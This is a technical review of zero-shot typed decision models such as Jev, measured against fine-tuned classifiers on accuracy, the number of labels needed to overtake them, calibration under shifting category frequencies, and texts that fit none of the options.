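Most of the prompted models discussed so far generate text, and a program must then find the category in it. Typed decision models, on the market since September 2026, return only a probability for each option the user supplies, and can be used without labelled examples at first. In the most detailed comparison with trained classifiers, the best-known of these models, Jev, was almost as good at recognising what users of a virtual assistant wanted, but much worse at judging financial news and hate speech. Its confidence on hate speech was also far too high, and labelled examples were needed to correct it.

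### Models that return only probabilities

TypeSafe AI released Jev on 14 September 2026. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, describes it as a model for decisions that software can use directly, with "calibrated" probabilities. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, explain that users can ask it to choose among up to 255 options, place a text on a scale of 2 to 10 described levels, or answer yes or no. The aircraft workshop would send a log entry with the options leak, crack and missing, each with a one-line description, and might get back probabilities of 0.86, 0.04 and 0.10.

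Deußer and colleagues paid $9.15 to send the service 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets. Saha (2026) notes in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI had all released rivals by 20 October.

Deußer and colleagues also gave the same requests to Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, and rescaled its probabilities for the permitted answers. Jev scored higher on 27 datasets and Qwen on nine, mostly by small margins. Their probabilities were about equally reliable on average. Jev therefore seems to be a strong zero-shot classifier with a convenient output, and its results are also evidence about zero-shot prompting in general.

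### Jev against a fully trained classifier

Iqbal and colleagues compared Jev with trained classifiers on five public English datasets. They fine-tuned the main trained classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large (a later and larger relative of BERT), on each dataset's full training set. Jev received the category names and one-sentence descriptions but no labelled examples. The scores are macro-F1.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Categories | Training labels | Jev | DeBERTa |
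|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | What does a user want from a virtual assistant? | 150 | 14,939 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| HWU64 | What does a user want from a home assistant? | 64 | 7,871 | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| TREC-6 | What type of answer does a question ask for? | 6 | 4,869 | 0.922 | 0.971 |
| Financial PhraseBank | Is a news sentence good, bad or neutral for the share price? | 3 | 3,090 | 0.752 | 0.870 |
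| HateXplain | Is a post hateful, offensive or neither? | 3 | 15,330 | 0.514 | 0.703 |

DeBERTa scored higher on all five, but its lead ranged from almost nothing to 19 points. On HateXplain, even a classifier that only counts words and word pairs reached 0.645 after training, well ahead of Jev. The line between hateful and offensive text depends on who drew it, unlike the meaning of a request such as "Set an alarm for six", which is much the same to everyone.

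The two assistant datasets were easier in this test than they would be in use. Iqbal and colleagues divided CLINC150's 150 categories into eight fixed groups and gave each model only the 18 or 19 options in the group that contained the right answer. On HWU64 they gave it 21 or 22. They had first tried listing the right answer with its closest neighbours, but a program could then pick the right answer without seeing the text in 97.6% of CLINC150 cases.

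Deußer and colleagues gave the same version of Jev all 150 categories at once, plus an option for requests that fit none of them. Its accuracy on the same 4,500 requests fell to 92.1%, from 97.8% when it chose within the right group. The extra option accounts for at most about one point of that drop. Iqbal and colleagues did not test DeBERTa on the full list, so the near-tie on CLINC150 may not hold when models choose from all 150 categories.

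Exposure to test data could also favour Jev, whose training data are not public. Two releases of Nimble-9B, an open typed decision model, show how large the effect might be. The release used by Iqbal and colleagues was trained on 2,676 generated examples and scored 0.872 on TREC-6. A later release, whose training data included 500 public TREC questions, scored 0.963. The training data may have differed in other ways, but the gain is about what one would expect from labels made for the task.

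Special training for decisions did not always help. The earlier Nimble-9B is the general model Qwen3.5-9B plus a small set of added weights, so the researchers could test it with and without them. The added weights made its confidence more reliable on both assistant datasets but lowered macro-F1 on financial news by 12 points. The model labelled 285 of the 565 neutral sentences positive with the added weights and 159 without them. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the generated training examples may reflect a different idea of "neutral", which would be another case of training data that did not fit the task. A second open model, Tev1-4B, scored 10 points higher than its base model on the same dataset, but the advantage disappeared when the base model received a plainer prompt.

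### How many labels it takes to overtake Jev

To find the break-even points, Iqbal and colleagues trained DeBERTa on sets of 100 to 5,000 labels and on the full set, with five runs at each size. They also tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a general language model with 4 billion parameters, on 100, 500 and 2,500 labels. For this they used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while a compressed copy of the model stays fixed. A tuned model counts as overtaking Jev at the smallest training set for which the whole 95% interval for the difference in macro-F1 is above zero.

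| Dataset | Categories | DeBERTa's lead with all labels | Labels DeBERTa needs | Labels per category | Labels tuned Qwen needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 3 | 18.9 points | 100 to 250 | 33 to 83 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial PhraseBank | 3 | 11.1 points | 250 to 500 | 83 to 167 | 100 or fewer |
| TREC-6 | 6 | 4.9 points | 1,000 to 2,500 | 167 to 417 | 500 to 2,500 |
| HWU64 | 64 | 3.6 points | 2,500 to 5,000 | 39 to 78 | 500 to 2,500 |
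| CLINC150 | 150 | 0.4 points | Not clear with 14,939 | More than 100 | 500 to 2,500 |

The leads in this table are averages over the five runs, so they differ slightly from the single-run scores above.

The tuned Qwen language model needed far fewer labels than DeBERTa. With 100 labels on CLINC150, which leave a third of the categories without an example, DeBERTa was 76.3 points behind Jev and Qwen was only 2.6 behind. With 500 labels, Qwen was ahead of Jev or within a point of it on all five datasets. Like the instruction-tuned models in the break-even study, Qwen could already interpret the category names before it was tuned.

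These counts leave out the full development set of 498 to 2,994 labelled texts that Iqbal and colleagues used to choose the training settings and when to stop training. The model trained on 100 financial sentences therefore also relied on another 775 labels. In a second round of experiments, they reserved a fifth of each budget for these choices and used no other labels. DeBERTa's score with 100 financial labels fell from 64.3 to 51.0 (macro-F1 multiplied by 100), but its break-even ranges stayed the same on every dataset. The tuned Qwen now only matched Jev on CLINC150.

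### Do more categories need more labels?

In this study, tasks with more categories needed more labels. Pecher and colleagues found the opposite in the break-even study. A tuned model needed 50 labels to overtake few-shot prompting on DBPedia, which has fourteen categories, but 9,000 on SST2, the film-review dataset, which has two.

Iqbal and colleagues point out that a fixed number of labels gives each category fewer examples when there are more categories. With 2,500 labels, a three-category task has 833 per category and CLINC150 has 17. Dividing their break-even points by the number of categories removes most of the trend, and HWU64 then needs about as many labels per category as HateXplain. But the same division makes the pattern in Pecher and colleagues' results steeper, so the number of labels per category can't be the whole explanation.

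The strength of the prompted model probably matters more. Both studies used the TREC questions with the same six categories. Pecher and colleagues' tuned models needed 30 labels to pass the best zero-shot model on average scores, while DeBERTa needed about 765 to pass Jev in a similar comparison of averages. The number of categories can't explain that 25-fold increase. The tuned models and training schedules also differed, so not all of it is due to Jev.

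A stronger prompted model leaves less room for improvement. In the table above, DeBERTa always needed more labels to get ahead when its lead with all the labels was smaller. This is partly arithmetic, because a tuned model passes a low score sooner than a high one. SST2 also fits this pattern, since it has only two categories but leaves little room for improvement. Jev got 96.4% of it right with no labels, more than Uddin and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa did with 8,192, although a public dataset of that age may well have been in Jev's training data.

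The kind of tuned model also matters. Ordinary fine-tuning adds an untrained output layer that represents "book a flight" and "cancel a flight" only as numbered categories, so it has to learn each one from examples. The tuned Qwen reads the category names, which is probably why having 150 categories hardly slowed it down.

Five datasets are too few to separate these explanations, because Jev was also strongest on the datasets with many categories. Still, the number of categories alone is a poor guide to how many labels a project needs. Testing the prompted model on a few hundred labelled texts would be a better guide.

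### What 90% confidence means

A classifier is calibrated if its answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To measure this, Iqbal and colleagues sorted the answers into 15 bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers. If band $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ answers, with average confidence $c_b$ and accuracy $a_b$, the expected calibration error is

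$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert a_b - c_b\rvert$$

Suppose a bank's classifier sorts 1,000 messages and its answers fall into three bands:

| Average confidence | Messages | Share right | Gap | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 90% | 5 points | 3.0 points |
| 75% | 300 | 60% | 15 points | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 100 | 60% | 10 points | 1.0 point |

The calibration error is 8.5 points. The formula ignores the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the last band adds to the error even though the classifier was underconfident there. A low error does not make a classifier useful. For example, if 80% of the workshop's entries are leaks, a program that always answers "leak" with 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

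Jev's calibration error was 0.7 points on CLINC150, 9.5 on financial news and 27.9 on HateXplain. On HateXplain it assigned at least 90% confidence to its answers for 45.5% of the posts, but only 67.4% of those 875 answers were right. A platform that acted automatically on them would expect at most one mistake in ten but make about one in three. DeBERTa was also overconfident, but 84.2% of its answers at that confidence level were right.

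Deußer and colleagues found the same pattern on 22 datasets. Jev's median calibration error was only 2.8 points, but the error was largest where accuracy was low. Faulty labels may explain some of this. The worst case was a set of tweets whose emotion labels were taken from their hashtags, and a model that confidently gives a sensible answer will look overconfident if the label is wrong. Faulty labels can't explain all of the problem on HateXplain, since DeBERTa did much better on the same labels.

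Overconfident scores can still be useful for ranking answers. On the banking queries with 77 categories, Jev was right on 79.7% of all messages and 96.3% of the half with the highest confidence scores, so a bank could automate that half and pass the rest to staff. The ranking helped little on HateXplain, where accuracy was 53.5% on all posts and 57.4% on the 80% with the highest scores.

*OmniDecisionBench* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 4.5 points for a newer version, Jev 1.14. That figure comes from a different collection of tasks, so it does not show whether the problem with hate speech remains.

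### When category frequencies change

Even a well-calibrated model can become unreliable when some categories grow more common. In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) argues that no model can be calibrated for every user at once. Two companies may define spam in the same way but receive very different amounts of it. Jev gives both companies the same probability for the same email, and that probability can't be right for both.

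If the messages within each category stay the same and only the frequencies change, the correction is simple. Let $\pi(c)$ be the old frequency of category $c$ and $q(c)$ the new one. The corrected probability is

$$p'(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\,q(c)/\pi(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c' \mid x)\,q(c')/\pi(c')}$$

Iqbal and colleagues give the example of a bank where complaints rise from 10% to 40% of messages after an outage. Suppose the model gives one message a 30% probability of being a complaint. Complaints are now four times as common, so 0.30 becomes 1.20. Other messages are two thirds as common, so 0.70 becomes 0.47. Rescaling these two values to sum to 1 gives a 72% probability of a complaint, so the model's prediction changes to complaint.

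The bank doesn't know the new frequencies, but it can estimate them without labels using expectation-maximisation (EM). A program averages the model's probabilities over all the new messages, which might give an estimate of 25% for complaints. It uses that estimate to correct each message's probabilities, averages them again, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

EM also needs the old class frequencies. For a trained classifier, these come from the training set. Jev has no training set for the task, so Iqbal and colleagues used its average prediction on ordinary texts. On financial news, that average was 41.0% for neutral, although 59.5% of sentences were neutral. Using the true figure instead made calibration worse than no correction, because EM then treated Jev's usual bias as a change in the news.

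When the test sets were redrawn many times with random category frequencies, moderate changes did little harm on average. Jev's error rate rose from 20.5% to 20.9% with a cut-off meant to accept the 80% of financial sentences it was most confident about. DeBERTa's error rate was 7.9% before the change, so the choice of model mattered far more than the change in frequencies. Averaged over 2,000 random changes, Jev's calibration error grew by at most one point more than DeBERTa's on any dataset. Some individual changes did much more harm, and one raised Jev's error rate on HateXplain by 22 points.

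These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers changed only the frequencies. After a real outage, the complaints would also be about different things.

### Corrections with and without labels

Labels can correct overconfidence. In temperature scaling, a program raises every probability to the power $1/T$, rescales the results to add up to one, and chooses the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled texts. With $T = 2$, probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 become about 0.68, 0.19 and 0.13, which lowers the confidence without changing the answer. Because the program chooses only one number, it can work with few labels. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026), Jev's answers with 60% to 70% confidence were right only 44% of the time. Temperature scaling with 50 labels cut Jev's calibration error by a third.

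A fuller version also learns an adjustment for each category, and EM can be run afterwards. The table shows Jev's calibration error, in points, after moderate changes in category frequencies.

| Dataset | No correction | EM (no labels) | Temperature scaling (labels) | Adjustment by category, then EM (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 27.1 | 25.4 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| Financial PhraseBank | 10.7 | 8.9 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
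| TREC-6 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| HWU64 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| CLINC150 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

EM removed less than two points of the error on HateXplain, while the best correction that used labels removed 20. Most of that error, which EM can't detect, existed before the frequencies changed.

Another method that needs no labels corrects a model using its output on an empty entry such as "N/A", as Zhao and colleagues did with GPT-3. This lowered macro-F1 for every untrained model on financial news and hate speech. Jev's score on financial news fell from 0.752 to 0.482. The method may work especially badly for Jev because Jev put almost all its probability on one option when given an empty entry.

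The labelled corrections used the full development sets, with 775 labels for financial news and 1,921 for hate speech. DeBERTa needed at most 500 labels to overtake Jev on financial news and at most 250 on hate speech. So where Jev's confidence most needed correcting, the labels used to correct it would also have been enough to train a better classifier. Recalibration makes more sense where Jev is already accurate, or where a project has only about 50 labels. *MedJev* (2026), a study of medical predictions, similarly suggests adjusting the probabilities with a small set of local labels, and using full training where that isn't enough.

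Yes/no questions also need checking against labelled examples, because the usual cut-off of 50% is often wrong. When Deußer and colleagues asked Jev many yes/no questions about the same text, one for each possible label, it gave "yes" an average probability of 21%, although "yes" was correct only 4% of the time. For eight kinds of unfair clause in terms of service, choosing the cut-offs on 1,000 labelled examples raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.75. For identifying legally void clauses in German contracts, F1 stayed at 0.20 because Jev could not tell void clauses from valid ones well enough for any cut-off to help.

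### Texts that fit none of the options

"COFFEE MAKER INOP" doesn't describe a leak, a crack or a missing part, but a classifier with only those three options has to pick one. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% can make the choice look confident. If a language model gives "leak" a probability of 0.018 and the other two 0.001 each, leak ends up with 90%.

Iqbal and colleagues had a simple program choose the group of options for each request. It chose the wrong group for 6.2% of CLINC150 requests and 7.0% of HWU64 requests, so the right answer was not on the list, and neither EM nor recalibration can add it. Jev's average confidence on these requests was still 78.5% and 76.4%, compared with 41.6% and 50.8% for DeBERTa, which makes DeBERTa's mistakes easier to catch.

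The obvious remedy is to add a "none of these" option. When Deußer and colleagues did so on CLINC150, Jev gave that label to 77.6% of the 1,000 requests that fitted no category, and 94.1% of its "none of these" labels were correct. Such requests made up 18% of the test, which is an unusually high share. If they made up only 1%, the same error rates would mean that more than half of the requests labelled "none of these" actually fitted a category.

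The wording of the prompt shifts the balance between missed cases and false alarms. Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt (2026), in *Prompting for the Unknown*, hid some categories in three datasets of customer requests. For each request, they gave four open language models similar labelled examples from the remaining categories. The models produced fewer false alarms when asked to name a category or answer "unknown" if unsure. When asked separately whether the request was an outlier, they detected more requests from the hidden categories and had a higher F1.

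Three kinds of small classifier, trained on five examples per category, did about as well as the prompted models on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. The two approaches tended to fail on the same familiar requests (a correlation of 0.50), but their mistakes overlapped much less on unfamiliar ones (0.14). On unfamiliar requests, one approach may therefore correctly classify a text that the other gets wrong.
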